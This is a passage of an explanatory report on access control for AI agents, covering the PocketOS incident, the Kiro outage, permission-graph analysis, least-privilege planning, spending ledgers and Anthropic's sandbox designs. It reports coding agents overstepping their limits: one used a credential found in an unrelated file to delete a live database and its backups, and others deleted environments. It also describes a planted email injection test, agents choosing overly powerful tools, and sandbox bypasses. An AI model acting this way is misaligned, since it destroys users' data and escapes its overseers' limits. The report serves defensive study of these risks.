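Under Article 14, overseers should understand what a system can and can't do. For an AI agent, that includes which data it can open and what it can change. All four approaches to limiting agents depend on somebody knowing this. People who write rules for a policy engine have to know which routes lead to the data, and people who issue a grant have to know what its credentials open. Classifiers and human approvers judge an action by what it appears to affect. In April 2026, a small software company learned that it had been badly wrong about what one of its access tokens could do.

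### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The company's founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

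The agent needed a token to send Railway that command, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know that it also worked for every other operation in Railway's programming interface (API), including `volumeDelete`. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the live database within nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to be gone too. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old.

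On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive git commands. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, as the Replit case showed. But an agent could follow the quoted rule and still delete the database, because deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command.

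Railway replied the following Tuesday in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirmed that the token covered the whole account. It also explained that Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the agent had used a "legacy endpoint" that deleted volumes immediately. Railway had protected one way of deleting volumes but not the other, which is the failure that complete mediation is meant to prevent.

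Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab answered that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, though he admitted that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Those options restrict where a token works, but he doesn't describe any way to restrict what it can do there, apart from a separate scheme for outside apps. A project token for the live system might therefore still have allowed the deletion.

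The data was recoverable. Railway keeps additional "disaster backups" at another site, and the old endpoint had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. According to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Crane reported on Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and restored the data within 30 minutes. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

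Crane had underestimated what the token could do. For more than 30 hours, he couldn't find out what the agent had destroyed, and he understandably overestimated the damage. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that a Railway employee blamed much of the delay on a support engineer who thought someone else was already handling the case.

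### From reading a file to deleting the backups

The agent could delete backups through a chain of permissions short enough to work out by hand, although nobody had given it that permission directly.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) represents an agent's effective permissions as a set of pairs, each consisting of an operation and a resource. To calculate them for PocketOS, we can start with what the agent openly had and apply three rules until they add nothing new:

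```
1. can read file F, and F contains token T
      => can use T
2. can use T, and T allows operation O on resource R
      => can do O on R
3. can delete volume V, and backup B is stored in V
      => can delete B
```

The second rule also requires a connection to Railway, which the agent had.

| Round | What the agent can now do | Fact that makes this possible | Who could have known it |
|---|---|---|---|
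| Start | Read local files, run commands, send web requests | The agent's setup | PocketOS |
| 1 | Use the domain token | The token is in one of those files | PocketOS |
| 2 | Delete the live volume, among much else | The token covers the whole account | Railway |
| 3 | Delete the customer's backups | The backups are in the same volume | Railway, and anyone who had read its documentation |
| 4 | Nothing new | | |

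The agent's effective permissions are everything in the second column. Railway's offsite copies never appear there, because nothing in the chain leads to them.

The table also shows where PocketOS or Railway could have stopped the agent or limited the damage. If the token hadn't been in a readable file, the agent couldn't have taken the first step. A token limited to the staging environment would have kept the agent away from the live volume. Storing the backups elsewhere wouldn't have prevented the loss, but Crane could have restored the database the same afternoon.

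The last column shows why nobody noticed the danger. Even if PocketOS had kept a careful list of its tokens, the entry for this one would have read "manages domains". Railway knew what the token allowed but had no reason to know it was in a file an agent could read.

A reviewer might still have stopped the request, because `volumeDelete` is an alarming word and nobody had asked for a deletion. But the request identified the volume only by an ID beginning `3d2c42fb` and didn't indicate that it held live customer data.

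### How these chains form in larger companies

A large company has many permissions to keep track of, and many of them come from groups that contain other groups. Suppose an administrator adds an invoice agent to a group called "Finance Tools" so that it can open one spreadsheet. Years earlier, another administrator made that group a member of "Month-End Close", which can change the ledger. The agent can now change the ledger, although neither administrator meant to allow that.

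Shared accounts have a similar effect. If five programs log in through the same service account, that account needs the combined permissions of all five, and an agent that uses it gets them all.

Old permissions also tend to stay in place. Agents often work through tool servers, whose credentials depend on roles and access lists that long predate the agents. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, these roles and lists change slowly and get reviewed "periodically, if at all".

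Passing on a credential is also easier than narrowing it first, a problem that *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) traces back to early capability systems. In 2025, for example, a malicious prompt ended up in Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, attributed this to "an inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the project's build settings (TechTarget, *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*).

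Sometimes two systems depend on each other in a way that nobody has written down or remembers at the right moment, as with SaaStr's shared database. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the site DataTalks.Club, was building a new website that shared infrastructure with the club's course platform. Chandler reports that Grigorev's Claude Code agent created some duplicates by mistake and, while trying to delete them, destroyed the platform's live database. AWS restored it within 24 hours.

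It is even harder to know what an agent can reach through remote tools, because they can change after a company approves them. Suppose a company lets its agent use a tool called `update_record` on a vendor's MCP server. If the vendor later connects that tool to a second database, the agent's effective permissions grow even though the company's settings haven't changed. The company could regularly check the tool's description for changes, but that wouldn't reveal that the server is using a new credential.

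Agents can also link systems by writing code that connects them, and people don't always check that code. TechTarget reports that in a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it. The survey measured code review, so it is only indirect evidence of how well companies know what their agents can access.

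### The Kiro disruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at AWS. The story, summarised by GeekWire, relied on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

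Amazon published an unusually sharp reply. It confirmed an interruption but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that in this case an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected".

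The outage and the overly broad role are therefore well established. The deletion is less certain because the reports of it come from anonymous sources, and TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it.

Accounts differ on whether a second outage affected AWS. Amazon called the claim that it did "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

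A similar argument followed in March, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) cites reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference disappeared before a meeting about the outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

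Amazon's distinction between user error and AI error matters much more for judging Kiro than for judging access control. By its own account, Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud providers, had a role that allowed more than people expected. Amazon is right that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with none. But using an agent makes it more likely that people will discover extra permissions only when the agent uses them.

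### A question no program can always answer

No program can determine from a system's permissions, for every possible system, whether an agent could ever obtain a particular right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved this in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

They represented a system as a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. The system also has a fixed set of commands for changing the table. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command for sharing a file might work like this:

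```
share_read(owner, friend, file):
    if owner has "own" on file:
        add "read" to friend's rights on file
```

A right "leaks" if some sequence of commands could put it in a cell that didn't contain it. A leak isn't always bad, since sharing a file with a colleague counts as one. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing from the table anyone you trust not to pass the right on, then checking whether everyone else could spread it.

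Their proof shows that such commands can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols. It works as follows:

- Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
- The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Another right of this kind marks the machine's position and current state.
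- Each move of the machine becomes a command that removes some of these rights and adds others. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new subject.
- One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

A program that could always determine whether that right leaks could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine ever reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no program can do that.

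In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the original paper, but neither affects this main result. They also thought its definition of a leak was odd, because it counts a right that someone loses and then regains. So they asked instead whether a particular user can ever get a right to a particular file that they don't have at the start. This is essentially Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara and file X, and no program can always answer it either.

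The result depends on how much freedom the commands have. With tighter restrictions, the question becomes decidable, meaning that a program can always answer it:

| Model | Is the question decidable? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Commands can combine any of the changes | No | |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes | A single command can't create a file and also record its owner |
| Nobody can create new subjects or objects | Yes, but the answer may take impractically long | Companies create accounts and files every day |
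| Take-grant | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system | Rights can spread only in a few fixed ways |

The take-grant model dates from the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. It represents a system as a graph, with arrows for rights. If an agent has a "take" right over a service account, it can acquire any right that account has. If it has a "grant" right over a second agent, it can pass its own rights to that agent. Even though the model allows unlimited new accounts and files, a program can quickly work out what an agent can reach.

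Harrison and colleagues warned against reading too much into their theorem. They compared it to a result about programming languages. No program can determine for every possible grammar whether it is ambiguous, but language designers can still prove that a particular grammar is unambiguous. Similarly, an analyst may be able to prove that a particular company's system is safe.

Companies can also ask the easier question of what an agent can reach on a given day. The PocketOS calculation answered this for a fixed set of files, tokens and volumes. It was certain to finish because the set was fixed and the rules only added permissions. Someone would have to repeat it whenever a token or a group changed.

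If an agent can create new tokens, an analyst can assume that it has every permission those tokens could carry. This will produce some false alarms, but the analyst won't miss a chain because of a new token. The hard part in PocketOS's case was getting the facts. Undecidability wasn't a problem, because the calculation takes three rounds.

### Mapping permissions as a graph

Permission-graph analysis does the same calculation for a whole company. The software represents accounts, groups, agents, credentials and data as points, and draws a link wherever one leads to another. *SoK* (2025) describes work that measures an action's impact by counting every resource a principal can reach through the graph. A security team could look for all the paths from the invoice agent to the payroll files, then remove a link that most of them share.

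The analysis is harder when agents work together. Suppose one agent can read customer records and write to a shared folder, while another can read that folder and email people outside the company. Each agent's permissions look reasonable, but together the agents could leak the records. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a way to screen for such combinations. A match means someone should review the configuration, but it doesn't prove that anyone has misused it or even that the whole path works in practice. A company with thousands of accounts could have many matches to review.

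A permission graph also doesn't show why an agent is acting. Surapani and colleagues recommend a separate graph for information flow. The permission graph might show that an agent is allowed to send an email, while the information-flow graph shows that a stranger's web page prompted it to. They want the system to check both graphs before each tool call.

Another approach is to allow delegation only to reduce authority, as macaroons do. *Bounded Agents* proves that if every agent in a chain passes on a narrower scope and a budget for potential harm that is no larger than its own, no agent can reach more than the one before it. This guarantee covers only authority that agents receive through the chain, so it would not cover the domain token that PocketOS's agent found in a file.

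### Limits that don't require a complete map

The simplest remedy is an inventory of agents, their owners, their tools and their credentials. Nobody can build a reliable permission graph without one. But people usually fill it in with what they believe is true, and it goes out of date, as Amazon's wiki did. For each credential, the inventory should record which actions the issuing system will accept with it, not just why somebody created it. The company also needs to scan its files for tokens that nobody remembers.

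On Railway's support forum, sungkhum raised the incident in a thread titled *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and another user replied that customers would be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file. That is sensible advice, but Crane didn't know he had one.

Default denial requires less knowledge because the company lists what the agent needs for its task and blocks everything else. It doesn't have to find every forgotten database first. If PocketOS had blocked the agent's commands from contacting Railway, the agent couldn't have used the token. However, the staging environment was apparently on Railway too, so the agent may have needed that connection. In that case, PocketOS would also have had to control which credentials the agent could use. Default denial also depends on a sandbox or some other boundary that the agent can't bypass.

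Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent that finds an old token on disk can still bypass the MCP server and call the API directly, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

Delayed deletion helps even when everyone has misjudged what an agent can reach. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it delays the deletion of backups too. If these delays had been in place, Crane could have undone the deletion himself on Friday afternoon.

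Somebody still has to notice the deletion in time, and 48 hours isn't enough if it happens on a Friday afternoon and nobody looks until Monday. The agent also mustn't be able to cancel the delay. A delay can also be confusing. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon kept repeating deletions that had already worked, because the volumes still appeared in the list. An agent could easily make the same mistake and start looking for a more drastic method.

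A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't help if an agent overwrites every price in a database or emails customer records to a stranger. Separate backups would help only with the prices.

Crane asked for several of these protections after the incident, including backups stored away from the original data, tokens limited to particular operations, and confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself. Chandler reports that Grigorev, after losing his database, added backups in more places, turned on deletion protection and began testing daily that he could restore his data, but none of his measures changed the Claude Code agent. PocketOS could have learned from a daily test like his that its newest usable copy outside the volume was months old.

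## Can the intended limits be written down precisely?

Even if PocketOS had known everything its agent could reach, someone would still have had to decide what the agent should be allowed to do and write that down in a form software could check. This usually has to happen before the agent has made a plan.

### One report, two plans

In their November 2026 survey, Zhou and Zhang argue that a task has no fixed list of required permissions, because the list depends on how the agent does the task. They return to the assistant that prepares a report from approved records, and compare two plans:

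| | Local plan | Hosted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Records it reads | The approved records | A broader set of records |
| Where it processes them | On the company's own systems | At an outside analysis service |
| Who else receives the data | Nobody | The company that runs the service |

Suppose the two plans produce equally good reports. An administrator who examines only the hosted plan may find that it needs every permission it requests. She could then approve it as meeting the principle of least privilege, even though the local plan would do the same job with less access and no disclosure.

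Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look for a plan that meets this condition:

```
A(π) ⊆ G
```

Here π is a plan, A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires, and G is the set of permissions the current grant allows. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The agent should choose a plan that does the job well enough and needs only permissions it already has. If the grant covers only reading and processing the approved records, the local plan passes and the hosted plan fails. If no adequate plan passes, the agent can request a specific addition to the grant, offer a more modest result or ask the user what to do.

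With this approach, the person who writes the grant doesn't have to predict the agent's plan, but she must choose G without knowing which plans exist. If G is too small, it rules out all the good ones. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising the work in stages. The agent would first get just enough access to find out its options, and would then propose a plan.

Current agents are not especially good at choosing plans that require little authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. One likely reason is that models rarely have information about how much authority each option requires.

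The same paper shows why one fixed set of permissions works badly for an agent whose tasks vary. A common type of GitHub token gives a coding assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. But its next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

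### Two smallest grants

Even when the plan is fixed, there may be no single smallest grant that covers it. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this against the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. One example is an agent that needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of these permissions would be enough:

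| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Operations it allows | 286 | 565 |
| Google services it reaches | 10 | 27 |
| Includes power to change BigQuery data | Yes | No |

Neither permission contains the other, so the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which one to grant. A company that fears damage to its data should prefer the read-only permission, while one that fears leaks from other services might prefer `bigquery`. Software that minimised the number of permitted operations would choose `bigquery`, letting an agent change data when its task only requires reading it.

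Xu found no single smallest grant for about 30–33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, but for only 3.2% of comparable Google tasks. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so the figures don't show how often working agents encounter this problem.

Microsoft also ranks its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ranks often don't help. In one case, either of two permissions would be enough for the same task. One allows 355 operations and the other 11, yet both have rank 4.

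When Xu had six leading models choose among permission grants, they avoided plainly excessive ones in 99% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1%, however, they picked a grant when another option was at least as safe on all four of Xu's risk measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### "Send this summary to Alice"

A limit can also start out precise and lose its detail on the way to the system that enforces it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice:

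| Stage | What it permits |
|---|---|
| The user's approval | Sending this summary to Alice |
| The written policy | Sending mail, if the content is this summary and the recipient is Alice |
| The credential | Sending mail |
| The mail service's check | Any message to anyone |

The policy is correct, the credential is genuine and the mail service checks it properly. The agent can still send the summary to Bob, because the credential has no place for a recipient. Zhou and Zhang express what went wrong as a condition that the system fails to meet:

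```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

In the formula, P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those controls would let happen. The function α (alpha) translates those events into the policy's terms. For example, it translates a call to the mail server into "the summary went to Alice". ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits.

The condition is that the policy must permit every effect the controls allow. If the policy doesn't permit emailing Bob, controls that would let such an email through violate the condition, even if the agent never sends one. Controls that block some permitted actions still satisfy it, though they leave the user with more work.

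A program can check this condition if people write the policy in a simple enough language, such as Datalog, and the agent can't bypass the controls. The translation α must also include every effect, which is probably the hardest requirement because somebody has to know what each tool really does. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that list the data a tool may read, where it may send the data and what it may change. If a tool's behaviour changed, it would need a new contract and a new check against existing grants.

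Most systems fall far short of precise limits. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they restrict which tools an agent can call but, by default, don't check whether the specific values in each call are authorised. A developer who wants to limit who an agent can send messages to, for example, has to add that check.

Sometimes the available permissions seem too coarse. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined the scheduling service Doodle, which needs to know when people are free and to create events. Its permissions let it read and edit every event on all of its users' calendars, and it retrieves the titles and descriptions before filtering them out. *OAuthHub* attributes this to Google's coarse scopes. But the map of Google Calendar's permissions in *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) includes one called `freebusy`, so Doodle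 may have requested more than it needed.

A good rule can leave some details open. The user may know only that the summary should go to "our contact at the partner company". If the company's directory identifies that person as Alice, the agent can fill in her name without going beyond the grant. If a document the agent reads contains an instruction to copy Bob as well, following it would extend the grant. Zhou and Zhang want systems to record which sources the agent may use to settle which questions, so that it can take facts for the summary from a document but can't add a recipient because of one.

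### One item, two buyers

Some limits depend on what has already happened. Suppose a user allows an agent to buy one item, and the agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. The user ends up with two items even though both purchasing agents obeyed their limits.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10, two agents can each spend 6 without breaking any rule they can check. Giving each agent a quota of 5 prevents this, but then neither can make a purchase of 6 even if the other spends nothing. The alternative is a shared ledger that checks the total.

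A ledger can still fail if two agents consult it at nearly the same moment. Atomic reservation prevents this by combining the check and the reservation into one step that nothing can interrupt:

| Step | Separate check and purchase | Atomic reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A checks and finds one item left | Agent A checks and reserves the item together |
| 2 | Agent B checks and finds one item left | Agent B asks for a reservation and gets a refusal |
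| 3 | Agent A buys | Agent A buys |
| 4 | Agent B buys | |

*Access Control for Agentic AI* proves that this works for any budget B. At every moment, the ledger maintains:

```
reserved + committed ≤ B
```

The ledger accepts a reservation only if the total of reserved and committed money stays within the task's budget, B. A completed purchase moves an amount from "reserved" to "committed", which leaves the total unchanged. Spending therefore can't exceed B, however many agents take part. The proof covers one task, so a user who starts ten tasks could still spend ten budgets. To prevent that, the company needs another ledger for the user's total.

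*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 overruns that happened in practice. Small errors in the accounting code can also defeat a sound design. When one agent gives budget to another, *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, subtracts that amount from the giver's budget. Version 0.0.3 let agents transfer negative amounts and so increase their own budgets. The next version fixed this.

### Retries that look like new requests

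If a purchase request times out, the agent can't tell whether the shop processed it. The ledger should keep the item reserved until someone finds out, as in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026). Releasing the reservation early could allow a second purchase.

Ordinary programs handle timeouts with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same each time the program retries an operation. A shop that supports such keys recognises the repeat and doesn't fill the order twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the request itself:

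```
key = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period)
```

A hash is a short code that changes if any of its inputs change. Using a hash as an order's key works for a program that resends exactly the same request. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan, such as rewording the order, splitting it in two or using a different tool. A reworded order gets a new key, so the shop treats it as a new order. The same happens if another agent takes over or the retry falls in the next time period. If the agent goes to a different shop, that shop has no record of the first order.

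*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) recorded how agents behave after timeouts. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got no response. It listed the account's recent posts and then published again, but the original post went through late, so the announcement appeared twice. In another run, the same model had attached its own key to a Mastodon post, and its retry was harmless.

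Models don't always use keys correctly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with a valid key and an irrelevant one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

A shared ledger covers some cases the keys miss. If the limit is one item and the ledger still holds the first reservation, it will reject a retry even if the agent has reworded it. But if the first order failed, the agent can't buy anything until somebody confirms the failure with the shop.

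### Who writes the rules

Administrators know the company's systems and policies, but they write rules before any particular task exists. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at setup, covering every tool its role might need. The agent then has all of these credentials for every task.

Users know what they want from a task, but the rules they write are often weakly enforced. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons. It concluded that end users mostly write rules in plain language and depend on the model to follow them, while developers write code or configuration files that fixed engines enforce.

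The evidence for end users is thin, because the review found only five features that let them write rules. Three of these, including Claude Code's instruction file, rely on the model to comply. Fixed software enforces the other two, a list of blocked commands in Claude Code and a set of permission options in GitHub's Copilot. Both have users name specific commands or tools instead of writing sentences. This suggests that the form of a rule matters more than who writes it, and that better menus could give ordinary users some of the protection developers have.

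A model could also turn the user's request into fixed rules. Wang and colleagues found four research systems in which a model generates the policy, but no products that worked this way as of April 2026.

One of the four is Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian built at Google and describe in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025). A model receives the user's request and some information the developer trusts, such as colleagues' email addresses and folder names. It then writes a policy for that one task, and ordinary code enforces the policy. The policy-writing model never reads incoming emails, so an attacker can't use one to change the policy.

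In their example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. Simplified, the resulting policy is:

```
send_email:    allowed if the sender is alice,
               the recipient is at work.com,
               and the subject contains "urgent"
delete_email:  never allowed
```

This rule is much narrower than general permission to send mail, but it also shows how hard "urgent" is to define. A reply to an email with the subject "Server down" would fail the test. A reply to an email with the subject "Urgent" would also fail, because the rule as written accepts only lower-case letters.

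Tsai and Bagdasarian tried four policies on 20 tasks involving files and email. They also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security problems:

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| No changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The results are encouraging but preliminary, because the test was small and used an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

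Conseca's policies depend on how well the model understands the user and the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that its guarantees assume the policy-writing model is itself safe. Models can also leave out rules. Wang and colleagues cite a different system in which a model produced only about 71% of the rules it should have. Conseca also can't plan for steps that depend on text the policy-writing model isn't allowed to read. If Alice asks the agent to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, the policy-writing model can't determine what to allow.

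MiniScope leaves less to a model's judgement. The agent submits its planned calls, and a solver finds the set of OAuth scopes that covers them with the lowest total weight. By default, a scope's weight is the number of operations it allows. The user can then approve the request once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with models that had the same information. Three commercial models, including GPT-5, found the smallest set of permissions in 70–83% of cases, while two open models did so in 20–34%. The solver also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only functions for reading emails but had permission to change and delete them.

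The solver can't check whether a plan is sensible. Given the hosted plan for the report, it would calculate exactly the permissions needed to send the records outside the company. In one of the paper's examples, an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. The solver correctly calculates that this requires full access to Gmail, and only the user's refusal to grant that access prevents the deletion. If the user had already granted it, MiniScope wouldn't stop the deletion.

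| Who sets the limit | What they know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator or developer | The company's systems and policies | Has to write rules before the task exists |
| User | What the task is for | Often writes rules that only the model's compliance enforces |
| Model (Conseca) | The request and trusted information | May misunderstand the task, and can't foresee steps that depend on unread text |
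| Solver (MiniScope) | The agent's planned calls | Accepts a bad plan as readily as a good one |

Noyan proposes combining several of these. Administrators would set a ceiling for each role and forbid dangerous combinations of permissions, and a classifier would choose a smaller set for each task. If the classifier made a mistake, an agent could get more permissions than its task needs, but never more than the ceiling allows.

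### When the rules are too tight

In Tsai and Bagdasarian's test, the policy that blocked all changes was perfectly safe, but the agent completed no tasks under it. Looser policies also stopped some legitimate work. They sometimes denied a harmless step that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent couldn't find another way to continue.

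A more capable agent would probably find another way, which may be unsafe. In experiments by Jha, Triedman and colleagues, agents often responded to simple errors by doing something dangerous, and a blocked agent is in much the same position. Tight rules therefore need boundaries that hold when the agent looks for a way past them.

People also get around rules that slow them down. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* predicts that users with narrow grants will approve broad increases to make progress. Zhu and colleagues report that people who build their own agents often give them full access because setting individual permissions is complicated. A developer who is tired of adjusting a narrow GitHub token might replace it with one that covers every repository, leaving the company worse off than if the token had been moderately broad from the start.

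More precise rules can burden users with more approval requests. In MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, permission to send Slack messages normally covers anyone in the workspace. They could limit it to one recipient, but left this as an optional extension because such detailed requests could cause approval fatigue. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, asking about each operation separately required four times as many confirmations as asking about groups of operations. Surapani and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure wrongly blocked actions and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks a system stops.

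Elastic least privilege is meant to make tight limits easier to work with. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. For example, a coding assistant might normally have permission to read one repository, and borrow permission to change its code while fixing a build. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time. In one suggested scheme, the amount used depends on the type of permission, with weights of 1 for reading, 3 for making changes and 9 for administering.

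The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. It is multiplied by 1.5 if the session already involves one of the properties and by 3 if it involves two, and no budget is large enough to allow the third. The model can compare these prices when it plans, which gives it the information about authority that current agents lack.

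Nobody has yet tested how well this works. An agent has no reason of its own to save its budget, so the paper relies on a separate credential issuer to enforce the limits. The owner still has to decide how much of the budget each permission should use.

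## Do technical boundaries hold against capable agents and attackers?

Permission budgets, policy engines, task tokens and approval steps restrain an agent only if it can't get credentials some other way. Companies usually try to prevent that by running the agent in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the system. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published detailed accounts of boundaries that failed to contain their agents.

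### Three designs for different users

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how the company isolates its agent in three products. The designs differ mainly because the products have different users.

When a user asks Claude for a chart on claude.ai, Claude may write and run a short program. The program runs on Anthropic's servers in a container, an isolated environment that Anthropic's system deletes when the session ends. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so a faulty program can't damage the files there. But Claude also can't work on those files directly, and it has no lasting workspace. Most of Anthropic's effort here went into ordinary server security, such as keeping customers' data separate.

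Claude Code runs on the developer's machine because it needs her files. Its sandbox uses isolation features built into macOS and Linux. Claude can read files and change those in the project folder, but it can use the network only where the developer allows it. The same limits apply to any program Claude starts.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent with open network access could send the developer's secret keys to a stranger. With unrestricted file access, it could alter the system and give itself network access. The sandbox starts quickly and reduced permission prompts by 84%. The developer still has to judge requests to run commands outside it, which requires understanding those commands.

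Claude Cowork is for office workers, so it runs Claude's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user picks a folder to share, and the code can't access her other files. She can share the folder as read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them. Her passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a limited token that Anthropic can revoke without locking her out.

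At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork was useless and Claude couldn't help fix the problem. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside the machine and kept only code execution inside, which the company says made little difference to security. It also moved out the MCP servers installed on the user's computer, partly because some had to work with local databases. The virtual machine no longer limits those servers, and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

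| | Where Claude's code runs | Main cost | What it could still harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | No lasting workspace or access to the user's own files | The contents of that session |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the developer's machine | The developer has to judge exceptions | The project folder, and anything she lets it reach |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's desktop | A slower start, and less visibility for security staff | The shared folder, and any service she connects |

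### Assumptions that proved wrong

Most of the failures Anthropic describes didn't involve anyone breaking the isolation itself. Its engineers had assumed something about the system that wasn't true.

Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Three of the flaws reported to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026 could be exploited before the developer answered, because Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and those settings could make code run. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project just to look at it might run the stranger's code without agreeing to anything. Claude Code now waits for the developer's answer before it reads the project's settings.

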